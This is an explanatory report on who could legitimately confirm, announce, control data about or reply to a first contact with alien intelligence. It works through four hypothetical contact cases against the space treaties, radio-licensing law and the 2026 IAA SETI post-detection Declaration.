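# Who decides after first contact with an alien intelligence: law, institutions and the comparison with AI

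## What contact could look like and what authority over it means

First contact is the moment when humanity first detects or meets an intelligence from beyond Earth. It has not happened. If it did, no person or body would have recognised authority to act for humanity as a whole, whether in answering a message or dealing with a visitor. Existing rules cover only part of the matter. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basis of international space law, governs what states do in space. Scientists who search for alien signals have a voluntary code for checking and announcing a find. The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a learned society, last revised it in June 2026.

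The Space Review's *Legal implications of an encounter with extraterrestrial intelligence*, an essay on the law that would apply if aliens came to Earth, finds that neither international nor space law directly settles who could negotiate and sign an agreement for humankind. Crawford (2026) starts from the science in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* and reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that neither individuals nor single states should take decisions that might affect the whole future of life on Earth, but that the world lacks the "global political architecture" to take them any other way.

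### The search so far

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, looks for evidence of alien technology without sending anything. Modern SETI dates to 1959, when Cocconi and Morrison calculated that human radio transmitters were becoming just powerful enough for human receivers to detect across interstellar distances (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022, *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*). Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or METI, is the deliberate sending of messages to possible aliens before anyone has detected any. The first modern attempt was the Arecibo message of 1974, a short radio description of Earth and humanity that astronomers aimed at a star cluster thousands of light-years away. Wright and colleagues found no significant restrictions on either activity beyond a general lack of government money. Private donors pay for most SETI and what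 little METI there is, although China's state-funded FAST telescope has SETI among its science goals.

SETI researchers hope to find a technosignature, which is observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used. The IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026; the "IAA Declaration") gives examples including narrow-band radio signals, laser light, excess infrared radiation from energy use on a huge scale, and artefacts. It leaves out UFOs in the Earth's atmosphere, now officially called unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). Crawford thinks UAP deserve study but sees no persuasive evidence that they have anything to do with aliens.

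A detection counts as confirmed once independent investigators have checked a technosignature and attribute it to extraterrestrial intelligence. As of early December 2026, no candidate has been confirmed. There are always candidates, and the current ones come from the Allen Telescope Array in northern California. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) describes an ongoing survey of the patch of sky directly opposite the Sun. An observer there would see Earth pass in front of the Sun once a year, and might pick that moment to transmit. The team's software found nearly 170 million narrow, drifting radio signals. The team masked the frequencies crowded with human transmissions, then compared a beam pointed at the target with one pointed slightly away, which left about 11,000 plots for people to inspect. Of the 8,473 labelled so far, 25 look interesting.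 Fourteen of those came from a single pointing in a single session, at almost the same frequency, so the 25 signals may well come from far fewer sources. The team is scheduling time to observe the ten sky positions involved again, and Shenandoah Country Q102's *Scientists Detect Dozens Of Mysterious Space Signals While Looking For Aliens* (2026), dated 1 December, still reports no proof of contact.

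Most candidates are ruled out at this stage. In September, *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (Starr, 2026) described a narrow signal from the direction of K2-155, a red dwarf 238 light-years away. It was one of two that stood out among 139,127 detections in FAST data, and astronomers had already traced the other to interference on Earth. By November, the evidence suggested that the K2-155 signal was interference too, according to *Chinese astronomers searched 33 star systems for alien signals* (ECOticias, 2026). In June, *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) reported that astronomers had looked for signs of technology on 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the solar system, and detected none.

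### Four test cases

Who may decide what depends a good deal on the form that contact takes. Four hypothetical cases cover most of the range:

- Case A: A radio telescope in one state receives an artificial signal from a star 40 light-years away. The team that finds it gets its money from another state. A question from Earth would take 40 years to arrive and the answer another 40 to come back, so a single exchange lasts 80 years.
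- Case B: Astronomers find a star that gives off more infrared heat than they can explain. Alien industry on a vast scale could look like this. So could some natural process that nobody has thought of.
- Case C: A private company finds a probe on an asteroid. No human made it, and it is silent.
- Case D: A craft of alien origin lands in the territory of one state.

SETI researchers have planned for Case A the longest, and its mix of private funding and publicly operated telescopes is already normal. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) gives the example of Breakthrough Listen, a philanthropic programme that uses such telescopes, among them Green Bank in the United States and Parkes in Australia. Garrett, who chairs the IAA's SETI committee, also points out that a signal of this kind may be a bare beacon, which shows only that a transmitter exists, or may carry content that people can recover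 and perhaps use, such as engineering knowledge. The difference may not be clear at first, since a plain tone could accompany a weaker, broader signal that only deeper observation would reveal.

*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) groups waste heat with leaked radio transmissions and abandoned probes as technosignatures that were never meant to advertise anyone's existence. Such evidence would be ambiguous in Case B. Wright and colleagues expect that it would prove nothing definite without other lines of support, and that discovery could be a long, continuous process with no single moment of contact. A rule that takes effect "upon detection" would then have no clear starting point.

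Crawford makes a serious argument for searching the solar system for alien artefacts like the probe in Case C. A radio search succeeds only if sender and receiver exist at roughly the same time (allowing for the signal's journey), whereas an artefact could have arrived at any time in the solar system's 4.5 billion years and still be here. If, very optimistically, one technological species arises in the Galaxy every year and lasts a thousand years, about ten billion have existed at some time, but only about a thousand exist now, the nearest probably several thousand light-years away. On those numbers, the makers of the probe are almost certainly gone, and the dispute over it would be among humans.

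Case D is the least supported as a forecast. This report includes it because it puts an alien presence inside a single state's borders, where that state's law applies first and its police respond first.

### Five decisions

"Who decides?" sounds like one question, but contact would raise at least five, and they need not fall to the same people.

Confirming means judging that the evidence really is of alien technology. This is mainly a scientific matter, and its difficulty varies enormously from case to case. In Case B it might take decades. In Case D the main worry would be a hoax or a secret human aircraft, and inspection could probably settle that fairly quickly.

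Announcing is a separate step, and the discoverer may lose control of it. Garrett recalls that the press learned about blc1, a candidate signal, before the analysis was finished. The signal turned out to be radio interference.

Control of the data covers the recordings, the sky coordinates and, for an object, physical access. In Case A this control would be short-lived, because other observatories need the details to check the claim, and after an announcement anyone with adequate equipment can record the signal independently. The company in Case C could keep control for longer because nobody else is near the asteroid. Garrett observes that confirming a bare beacon more or less settles how to handle it. If the signal carries a message that people can exploit, whether to release it becomes a separate and weightier decision, because nobody can take the material back once copies have spread.

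Contact would also require decisions about whether to reply, what to say and in whose name. The 2026 IAA Declaration asks researchers to wait for international consultations before replying, and leaves the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), which described the Declaration's drafting, listed that procedure among the work still to do.

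Decisions about handling an object or a visitor arise only in Cases C and D. They include whether to move or open a probe, and whether to quarantine, shelter or detain a living visitor. These decisions could not wait for an 80-year exchange of messages, and somebody on the spot would make the first of them within hours.

### What "authority" can mean

People use the word "authority" for at least three different things, and much of the confusion about first contact comes from mixing them up. The first is the practical ability to act. The second is legal competence, which is a power that the law confers. One form of it is jurisdiction, a state's legal power to make and enforce rules over a place, person or object. The third is legitimacy, which means that the people a decision affects have good reason to accept that the right person or body made it. Legitimacy matters most for representation,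 which is acting in the name of others with a recognised claim to do so.

In Case A, different actors would hold each of these. Practical ability would start with the observatory staff, who have the recordings and know where to point the dish, and with the donor abroad, who can stop the funding. Others would soon have it too. Garrett notes that some large corporations own computing power, AI systems and ground stations that would let them receive and decode a strong signal themselves, with no duty to tell anyone what they found. Anyone with a strong enough transmitter could send a reply, and Garrett expects commercial or self-appointed attempts to do so on humanity's behalf.

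Legal competence is divided between states. The state where the telescope stands can make law for the observatory and its staff, and the donor's home state can regulate the donor. Neither has any general power over a radio dish in a third country, whose government may take a quite different view on answering.

None of these actors has much legitimate claim to speak for eight billion people. Crawford regards the United Nations as the closest thing to a suitable institution, but doubts that it could do the job as it now stands, given its record on climate change and war. The people with the telescope would therefore have a weaker claim to represent humanity than the UN, which might have no telescope.

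Astronomers do have a kind of authority. Garrett thinks the trust earned by an open, reproducible scientific account may be the SETI community's most effective tool in a contest with states and companies. That seems right for confirming a signal, which is a factual question that calls for expertise. Such trust is a much weaker basis for choosing a reply, because an expert in radio interference has no special standing to decide whether humanity should reveal itself.

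In Case A, no one has a decision right over the reply, meaning the recognised power to settle that question for everyone concerned. A decision right requires legal competence and a fair measure of legitimacy, and it is of little use unless someone can also ensure that the decision is followed.

### How international law binds, and whom

Whether anyone could acquire such a right depends partly on how international law works. States make most of the rules by agreeing to them, and there is no world legislature that could pass a statute on first contact.

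The clearest form of agreement is a treaty. Under Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. If forty governments agreed by treaty never to answer an alien signal alone, a state outside the treaty could still lawfully answer one.

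Custom can reach further, since it binds states generally without any signature. The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) requires both a general practice and its acceptance by states as law. A habit that states follow out of convenience is therefore not custom, and a resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule by itself, though it may serve as evidence of one. No state has ever had to respond to a confirmed detection of alien intelligence, so there is no practice to examine. Older and more general rules would still apply, such as a state's power over its own territory, which would matter a great deal in Case D.

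Soft law consists of agreed principles that guide conduct without binding anyone legally. All three versions of the IAA Declaration, from 1989, 2010 and 2026, are soft law. Wright and colleagues say the first has no binding force, and Crawford calls the current guidelines voluntary and unenforceable. The Declaration's clause on replies is a commitment among researchers, and a foreign ministry could disregard it without breaking any law. The essay in The Space Review acknowledges that the scientists' protocol does not bind governments, but a few paragraphs later it wrongly claims that the clause "expressly prohibits" countries from contacting aliens on their own. Soft law can become legally binding, though. If an observatory wrote the same clause into its terms of use, the clause would bind the telescope's users by contract.

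The last complication is enforcement. Treaties mainly bind states, but the people most likely to make first contact are astronomers, donors and companies. International obligations usually reach them through national law, such as a statute, a licence or a condition on a grant. Suppose a treaty required the finder of an alien artefact to leave it untouched, and the home state of the company in Case C had joined the treaty but never passed a law to carry it out. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would prevent the state from using its own law as an excuse, and other governments could hold it responsible. But in many legal systems, a court would have no rule to apply against the company, which could continue drilling.

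## What the space treaties require of states

That treaty is imaginary, but the company in Case C would already be working under a real one, the Outer Space Treaty, which entered into force in October 1967 and has seventeen short articles. In *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where states negotiate space law, counted 116 parties at the start of 2025. Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, bringing the total to 118. Every state that has launched its own astronauts is a party.

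In *SETI and International Space Law*, the Scottish law professor Lyall (1997) searched the UN's five space treaties for rules that bear on SETI and found little, because the subject had not occurred to the people who negotiated them. Lyall also warns that where hard rules are scarce, it is tempting to present the law one would like to have (*lex ferenda*) as the law that exists (*lex lata*). This warning applies to a good deal of writing on first contact. For example, "Humanity has a right to know about a detection" may be a good moral claim, but it is a legal claim only if some rule supports it.

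Where no rule applies, states are generally free to act. The usual authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to presume limits on what states may do. Lyall draws on the case for the principle that what is not prohibited is permitted, and concludes that SETI is plainly lawful. He notes that the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons cast some doubt on whether the principle is that simple, and general duties, such as the duty not to damage other states, still apply in space. Even so, anyone who thinks that international law bars a government from hiding or answering a signal has to identify the rule that forbids it.

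### Exploration for all mankind: Articles I, III and IV

Under Article I of the treaty, the exploration and use of outer space "shall be the province of all mankind" and must benefit all countries (United Nations, 2002). The quoted phrase describes an activity and does not make what explorers find common property. The article also provides no method for dividing benefits and no body to do it. If a government learned some useful engineering from an alien artefact and kept it to itself, other states could fairly accuse it of ignoring Article I, but they would struggle to show exactly what it owed them.

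Article I also gives all states free access to all areas of celestial bodies and freedom of scientific investigation, and requires them to "facilitate and encourage" international cooperation in that investigation. In Case C, a second state could therefore send its own spacecraft to the asteroid, and the company's home state could not lawfully close the asteroid to others. Article II also rules out any national claim to it. However, freedom to investigate does not include a right to see somebody else's data.

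Article III requires parties to conduct their space activities in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter. If two states raced to the probe, the Charter's ban on the use of force would apply as it does on Earth. Article IV allows parties to use celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, fortifications and weapons tests on them. It allows military personnel to do scientific research, so a government could send air force engineers to study the probe as long as they did not fortify the site.

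These articles regulate how states behave towards each other. None deals with how humans should treat an alien or who should speak to one.

### Article V and the "envoys of mankind"

Article V requires parties to regard astronauts as "envoys of mankind in outer space", but the duties attached to that phrase concern rescue, not negotiating for Earth with an alien. States must help astronauts in distress, and must promptly return those who make an emergency landing abroad or at sea to the state that registered their spacecraft. The 1968 Rescue Agreement sets out in more detail how states must find, help and return a spacecraft's crew.

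An ordinary diplomat has a government that appoints, instructs and can recall them, and a host government that accepts their credentials. Article V provides none of this for astronauts. It gives them no power to make promises, and nobody could instruct them on behalf of mankind. It obliges states to treat astronauts in a certain way, but an alien government that never joined the treaty would owe them nothing under it. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which far fewer states have joined, makes the diplomatic reading look even odder. Its Article 10 gives everyone on the Moon the status that Article V gives astronauts, so if the title brought diplomatic powers, future tourists and mining engineers there would have them too.

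A less famous paragraph of Article V, which would matter more after contact, requires a party to "immediately inform" the other parties or the UN Secretary-General of any phenomena it discovers in outer space that could endanger the life or health of astronauts. There is no exception for secrecy or inconvenience. An unidentified craft on course for a crewed space station would clearly trigger this duty, but a faint signal from 40 light-years away or a silent probe on an asteroid with no people nearby would not. Even when the duty applies, a state can meet it by telling the Secretary-General and need not tell the public.

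### Private missions and Article VI

Under general international law, a state is not usually responsible for what private people do. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, however, makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. It also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. At the May 2025 session of COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee, some governments said they wanted to stress this article as private groups do more in space, according to the United Nations report on the session.

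Under Article VI, the home state of the company in Case C is responsible if the company's conduct breaches the treaty. The state can also write conditions into the company's licence, such as a duty to report unusual finds or to stop work until an official has looked at them. Article VI does not require either condition, and a prospecting licence could easily have no clause that covers an alien probe. The treaty also does not define "appropriate", so if a company has its headquarters in one country, launches from another and runs its spacecraft from a third, the three governments may disagree about which of them should supervise it.

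### Does Article XI compel disclosure?

Article XI is the usual basis for the claim that a government would have to tell the world. Parties "conducting activities in outer space" agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and the international scientific community of the nature, conduct, locations and results of those activities. The information should then be spread immediately by the Secretary-General, who has delegated such duties to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), according to UNOOSA's *Space Treaty Implementation*.

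In *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026), the International Institute of Space Law reads the word "results" in Article XI broadly, to include scientific findings, data, and unexpected events that bear on safety. On that reading, if a spacecraft found an alien probe, the discovery would be a result of the mission.

The duty in Article XI applies only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Lyall thinks that any lawyer "worth his salt can use" those words "to justify almost any secrecy". The International Institute of Space Law, a non-governmental body that advises COPUOS, is more hopeful about good faith, but it still calls the article "not strictly a mandatory reporting regime" and accepts that how much a state shares may vary with national security and the sensitivity of the mission. The article sets no deadline, format or penalty.

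State practice supports the weaker reading. The institute counts slightly more than sixty submissions that refer to Article XI, or about one a year since the treaty came into force. They mostly contain safety assessments for nuclear power sources, information on lunar missions, and the kind of details states give when they register a spacecraft. States rarely report military missions, and their reports on missions with both civilian and military uses tend to describe only the civilian side. Some governments have reported for private companies. For example, UNOOSA's *Index of Submissions by States under Article XI* lists Luxembourg's April 2025 notification about a lunar mission by ispace Europe. COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee has been working on a voluntary standard template for reports. A United Nations transcript of its April 2026 session records general agreement on the draft, with the aim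 of finalising it at the next session.

Lyall may slightly overstate how much the qualifying phrase excuses. A government that concealed a find for twenty years purely to profit from it would struggle to argue in good faith that disclosure had not been "practicable". But it could usually give a better reason, such as that it was still checking the evidence or that a rival might misuse the technology. The treaty sets up no court or inspector to test such an explanation. Article XI would therefore give other states good grounds for demanding information about an alien artefact, but very little help if the government refused.

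### Telescopes on the ground

For SETI, the qualifying phrase may matter less than the words "in outer space". Even on the International Institute of Space Law's broad reading, "activities in outer space" means operations in Earth orbit and beyond, and on the Moon and other celestial bodies, which excludes a radio telescope on Earth. Article VI uses almost the same words, so it does not require a government to authorise or supervise a private group that listens from the ground for signals.

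Several provisions, however, have looser wording. Articles I and III cover the "exploration" of outer space, and Article IX mentions "studies" of it. Astronomers explore and study space in any ordinary sense of those words. Lyall himself combines Articles I and IX to argue that states should do more to help and protect SETI, particularly against radio interference. If that is right, the general duty to cooperate might extend to a ground-based observatory, though this would still fall far short of a duty to report a signal.

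The duty to warn of danger in Article V is harder to interpret. It covers phenomena that states "discover in outer space", which could refer to where the phenomenon is or where the discovery happens. The first reading fits the duty's purpose better, since astronauts need the same warning whether a hazard is detected from the ground or from space. A state whose ground-based telescope detected a dangerous object near a crewed spacecraft should probably assume that it has to report the object.

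Strangely, this means a state would have to deal with Article XI if a telescope it was responsible for picked up the signal in Case A from orbit, but not if a dish on the ground picked up the same signal.

### Contamination, consultation and visits: Articles IX and XII

Article IX is the closest the treaty comes to a quarantine rule. Parties must explore celestial bodies in a way that avoids their "harmful contamination" and avoids adverse changes to the Earth's environment from "the introduction of extraterrestrial matter", adopting appropriate measures where necessary. An alien probe brought back from an asteroid would be extraterrestrial matter. The treaty does not specify how clean an outgoing spacecraft must be or how tightly a returning sample must be sealed.

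The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific organisation, fills in the detail with a planetary protection policy that sorts missions into five categories by destination and activity. A flight to a body of little biological interest faces few requirements, while a Mars lander has to meet strict limits on the microbes it carries. The fifth category covers missions that return to Earth. If a sample might contain life, the policy calls for keeping it sealed during the return and afterwards, until tests or sterilisation make release safe.

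The policy is voluntary, although major space agencies build it into their own mission rules and governments can make it a licence condition. It is also poorly suited to alien technology. For samples from small bodies such as asteroids, COSPAR's test relies on questions about natural history, for example whether the body ever held liquid water and whether radiation has already sterilised the material. A reviewer could learn little from the answers about a manufactured object that had come from somewhere else, and nothing about non-biological hazards, such as a power source that still works.

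Article IX also requires a state to hold "appropriate international consultations" before going ahead with an activity in outer space if it has reason to believe that the activity could cause harmful interference with other parties' peaceful exploration and use of space. This applies to its nationals' plans as well as its own. In Case C, the rule would apply if the company planned to blast the probe loose while another state's spacecraft was working nearby. The duty to consult does not give the other state a veto. A worried state may also request consultations, but Article IX does not specify what happens if nobody agrees to hold them. Article 15 of the Moon Agreement fills that gap for the agreement's own parties by requiring a state that receives such a request to enter into consultations without delay.

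The consultation rule in Article IX is difficult to extend to a government's reply to a signal. The argument for extending it is that a reply might attract something dangerous, which would interfere with everyone's use of space. But a transmitter on the ground is not obviously an activity "in outer space", and the rule protects other states' space activities rather than humanity in general. The state would also need "reason to believe" that harm could follow, and at present nobody has evidence of how any recipient would behave. There is a decent case for a duty to consult before replying, but it looks like *lex ferenda* in Lyall's sense.

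Article XII requires stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable advance notice. This right most naturally covers the company's lander and drilling gear, not the alien probe. The article does not specify whose equipment must be open, but its references to reciprocity and to a facility's "normal operations" imply a human operator who can receive the notice. Other states could probably still approach the probe under Article I's guarantee of free access. Either right is useful only to a state that can reach the asteroid.

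### The Moon Agreement and "organic life"

One provision in the UN space treaties clearly refers to life beyond Earth. Article 5(3) of the Moon Agreement requires parties to promptly inform the Secretary-General, the public and the international scientific community of "any indication of organic life" that they discover in outer space. The same duty covers anything they discover there that could endanger human life or health.

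In some ways, Article 5(3) is the disclosure rule that people hope to find in Article XI. It requires states to inform the same three audiences, and to do so "promptly". Article 5(1), which covers routine information about missions, qualifies its duty with "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Article 5(3) omits that phrase, which suggests the drafters chose not to soften the duty. The threshold is also low, because an "indication" is much less than proof.

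The rule still fits first contact poorly. It applies to states "in carrying out activities under this Agreement", and the agreement covers the Moon and other celestial bodies in the solar system, apart from the Earth. A ground observatory that detects a signal from a distant star is not carrying out such an activity. The word "organic" is also a problem. Lyall considers organic life "a far remove" from extraterrestrial intelligence, and he has a point, because a radio signal or a metal probe is not organic. A probe could reasonably be taken as an indication that living beings once built it, but a government that wanted to keep quiet could answer that the makers might have been machines, or that the drafters were thinking of microbes.

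The agreement's greater weakness is that few states have joined it. COPUOS counted 17 parties at the start of 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* lists Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Pakistan among the parties. France and India signed but never ratified, the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. Lyall traces much of the reluctance to Article 11, which declares the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and promises an international regime to govern their exploitation. States that stayed out because of mining are therefore not bound by the rule on life either. With so few parties, it would also be hard to argue that Article 5(3) has become customary law.

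### Radio rules and the power to license

The space treaties contain little on who may transmit, but radio law contains more. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Its founding treaty has 194 parties in COPUOS's table, far more than the Outer Space Treaty, and the ITU's Radio Regulations also have the force of a treaty.

As Lyall describes the system, the Regulations divide the radio spectrum into bands and allocate each band to one or more kinds of service, such as broadcasting, satellite links or radio astronomy. Each station then needs an assignment (permission to use a particular frequency) from the state with jurisdiction over the transmitter. That state notifies the ITU, which checks the assignment against the allocation table and the assignments other states have already registered. If two assignments would interfere,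 the one registered earlier normally has priority.

These rules give listeners limited help. The only mention of SETI that Lyall found is a footnote recording that some countries search for artificial signals in three frequency ranges, one of them from 1,400 to 1,727 megahertz. Other services may transmit in most of that range, but another footnote prohibits all emissions from 1,400 to 1,427 megahertz. This band includes the natural frequency of hydrogen, 1,420 megahertz, which SETI researchers have long regarded as an obvious place for a signal. The current Regulations keep both footnotes. If the signal in Case A arrived on the hydrogen frequency, a reply on the same frequency would therefore break the rules.

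Article 18 of the Regulations, which covers transmissions in general, bars any private person or company from operating a transmitting station without a licence from the government concerned. This is probably the strongest legal control over messages to aliens. A government has to grant permission before the transmission starts, the requirement applies to individuals as well as states, and national authorities can usually enforce it with fines or by seizing equipment. No provision of the Outer Space Treaty has all of these features. Bilder's *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* (2020) mentions a message that the group METI International sent from a Norwegian antenna towards a star 12.4 light-years away. Under radio law, Norway was the only country with a say over that antenna, even though the message was meant to tell its recipients about all of humanity.

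But this control has large gaps. Licensing exists to prevent interference, so a regulator normally looks at frequency, power and location, and may have no legal ground for refusing a message because of its content or destination. Some powerful transmitters, such as planetary radars, already have permission to send strong beams into the sky. A government that wants to send a message can license itself, and the ITU's constitution leaves states largely free to run military radio installations as they choose. Lasers are outside the system because the Regulations stop at 3,000 gigahertz, well below the frequency of visible light.

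Other states would also have little reason to complain under these rules. Lyall observes that real disputes over ordinary radio services have been few, "thanks to the laws of physics", because two stations that interfere with each other both suffer, so both governments want a settlement. A short, narrow beam aimed at a star may not disturb anyone's service. If neighbouring states still objected, they would be objecting to the message, which the ITU has no procedure for judging.

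### Cases A and C under these rules

The treaties would settle almost nothing in Case A. The team used a ground-based telescope, so Article VI does not require its government to supervise the search and Article XI does not require anyone to report the result. Article V does not apply because the signal poses no danger to astronauts. The donor's home state has even less connection with the discovery. The treaties would permit publishing the sky coordinates that evening or keeping them secret for ten years, although national law or the donor's contract might not.

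Radio law would start to matter when someone wanted to reply. The observatory would need a licence to transmit to the star. Its government could refuse one if national law allowed, or grant one without asking any other state. If the team went to a second country with a more relaxed regulator, the first government would have no say over the transmitter there. Radio law might also help astronomers who wanted to keep listening. They could ask their governments to keep the signal's frequency clear, but if it fell in a band that satellite operators use, the governments would usually have no obligation to agree.

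Much more law applies to Case C. The company is active in outer space, so its home state must authorise and supervise the mission and is responsible for it. The discovery of the probe is a result of that mission, and Article XI requires the government to disclose it as far as is feasible and practicable. In the first weeks, officials could reasonably withhold the news while they checked whether the probe was a forgotten human spacecraft. A year later that would be a poor excuse, and they would probably cite commercial confidentiality or national security instead.

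If the company were Australian, Article 5(3) of the Moon Agreement would also apply, and Australia would have to decide whether a manufactured object was an "indication of organic life". The United States would not have to decide this for an American company.

If the company left the probe where it was, other states could send spacecraft to look at it and ask to visit the company's equipment. If the company wanted to drill into the probe, its government would have to consider contamination and, if drilling might harm another mission, consult other states first. If the company brought the probe to Earth, the duty to protect the Earth's environment would apply, and the government could require containment on COSPAR's model. Foreign inspectors would then have no right under Article XII to see the probe, because the article covers equipment on celestial bodies, not laboratories on Earth.

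## The scientists' rules for confirming and announcing a detection

The treaties leave the team in Case A free to publish its signal or keep quiet about it, so the most detailed guidance comes from the team's own profession. The current IAA Declaration, dated 1 June 2026, is four pages long and has eight principles. Seven cover how to check a possible discovery, announce it and handle the data, and one covers replies to aliens.

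### From candidate to announcement

Under Principle 1 of the IAA text, anyone who thinks they have found extraterrestrial intelligence should try to verify the find with other investigators. Ideally, more than one organisation would examine it, using several facilities and different instruments and methods. Independent checks matter because a fault or local interference can produce the same false signal twice at one telescope. According to the principle, checking may take a long time and may never give a definite answer.

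Under Principle 2, researchers have "no obligation to disclose verification efforts until a discovery is confirmed". They may still speak before then, and may need to in order to dispel rumours. If a candidate has already become public and turns out not to be alien, the team should promptly say so. Individual researchers may refuse to talk to the media, but their institutions should answer reasonable questions honestly and take steps to keep the researchers safe. *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) lists this split between personal and institutional duties among the main changes from the previous version.

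Under Principle 3, a detection is confirmed when the other investigators involved agree that the evidence is due to extraterrestrial intelligence and the discoverers judge the degree of certainty credible. No outside body has to certify the result. The discoverers or their institutions should then promptly and openly inform the public, the scientific community and the UN Secretary-General, and they should have the opportunity to make the first public announcement. This is a professional courtesy, and the Declaration sets no penalty for a rival who publishes first.

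A formal report containing the data, the analysis and any message content should follow the same principle and go to the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the ITU, COPUOS and several other bodies. The report should also be peer-reviewed, which can take months, and the text is unclear on whether the announcement has to wait for the review. A team with a strong signal probably would not wait if the news were starting to leak.

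Principles 4 and 5 are meant to protect the evidence. Researchers should store the data in at least two repositories in different locations, keep tamper-proof records, and seek international agreement through the ITU to protect the signal's frequency. In Case A, a second copy abroad would make it harder for either the donor or the telescope's host government to suppress the recording. The storage rule applies "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", the same qualification that weakens Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty.

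Garrett, who led the revision, promised in Cooper's (2026) *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that every dataset and every line of analysis code would become public after confirmation. The Declaration's commitment is weaker, since it calls for researchers to share data and code with other scientists but only encourages open-access publication of the verification data. Principle 8 also commits researchers to comply with relevant laws, so if a government lawfully ordered the team to keep its data secret, the Declaration would give the team no ground for refusing.

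### What the Declaration leaves out

The Declaration does not cover extraterrestrial life in general, so it would not apply if a rover found microbes on Mars. It also does not cover METI.

The third exclusion, UAP in the Earth's atmosphere, caused more argument. According to Cooper, most of the IAA's SETI Committee opposed including UFOs because they thought the claims lacked scientific rigour, while some members, including the astronomer Avi Loeb, wanted them in. Garrett settled the matter by limiting the rules to phenomena above the Kármán line, the conventional boundary of space at an altitude of 100 kilometres. The preamble to Durham University's *Declaration on SETI and UAP Research* (2025) instead treats the astronomical search and reports of unknown phenomena on Earth as parts of one subject that needs serious research.

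The boundary has odd results in the test cases. The Declaration covers the probe in Case C because an artefact counts as a technosignature, although it was hardly meant to guide a mining company that never took part in SETI. In Case D, astronomers who spotted the craft on its way to Earth could follow the principles. But if nobody noticed it until it was in the atmosphere, it would be a UAP, and the Declaration would offer no guidance to the police officers who reached the landing site.

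### Three versions compared

The first version of the rules was the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). A shorter version replaced it in 2010, and the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* reproduces that version.

| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | Institutions and individuals who become parties | Individuals and institutions who sign | Everyone taking part in the scientific search, with no signatures |
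| What counts as evidence | A signal or other evidence, if alien intelligence is the most plausible explanation | A signal or other evidence that the investigators agree is alien | Any technosignature, including waste heat and artefacts, under the same test of agreement |
| Whom to tell before announcing | All other parties and the discoverer's national authorities | Only those helping to check | Only those helping to check |
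| Whom to tell after confirmation | The public, observers worldwide, the UN Secretary-General and seven international bodies | The public, scientists, the UN Secretary-General and the IAU | The public, scientists, the UN Secretary-General and a longer list of scientific, legal and UN bodies |

In all three versions, the notice to the UN goes to the Secretary-General, not the Security Council. The 1989 text tied this notice to Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, though that article applied only loosely to astronomers using telescopes on the ground. The later versions dropped the reference.

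The 2026 text also drops the instruction to tell national authorities. Under the 1989 text, the team in Case A would have had to work out whether that meant authorities in the country where the telescope stands, the one where the team's funding comes from, or both. Now a team can announce a detection publicly without telling any government first. That removes one way for a state to get a head start, although an intelligence agency may find out without being told.

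All three versions are soft law. The SETI League (2010), an American non-profit, was the first organisation to sign the 2010 text, and acknowledged in its press release that the provisions were not binding on scientists or their organisations. The 2026 text is if anything gentler, since it says that a discoverer "should" report a confirmed detection, where the 2010 text says "shall". *Scientists Unveil New Rules for Announcing Alien Contact* (Curl, 2026) wrongly says that researchers "are required" to notify the public and the Secretary-General. Garrett himself writes that openness binds only those who choose to observe it, and that states and corporations are not parties to the protocols.

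### How the 2026 text came about

By the mid-2010s, the 2010 version of the protocols looked dated. *FoundThem* (Forgan and Scholz, 2016) pointed out that news now spreads and changes online far faster than it did when the protocols were first drafted. *A Report on The IAA Permanent SETI Committee's Review*, which covers an earlier review begun in Adelaide in 2017, warned that poor handling of social media could damage the field's credibility.

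The committee set up a task group in 2022, which presented a draft in Milan in October 2024. According to Garrett and colleagues, committee members then had three weeks in spring 2025 to score each principle from 1 to 10 and add comments, and about 15% did. The task group sorted the comments with help from ChatGPT and wrote a new draft. In August it invited more than 350 people to comment, including early-career researchers, experts in space law and members of the wider SETI community, and received 30 responses. Of the 27 people who rated their overall satisfaction, more than 70% gave the draft at least 8 out of 10.

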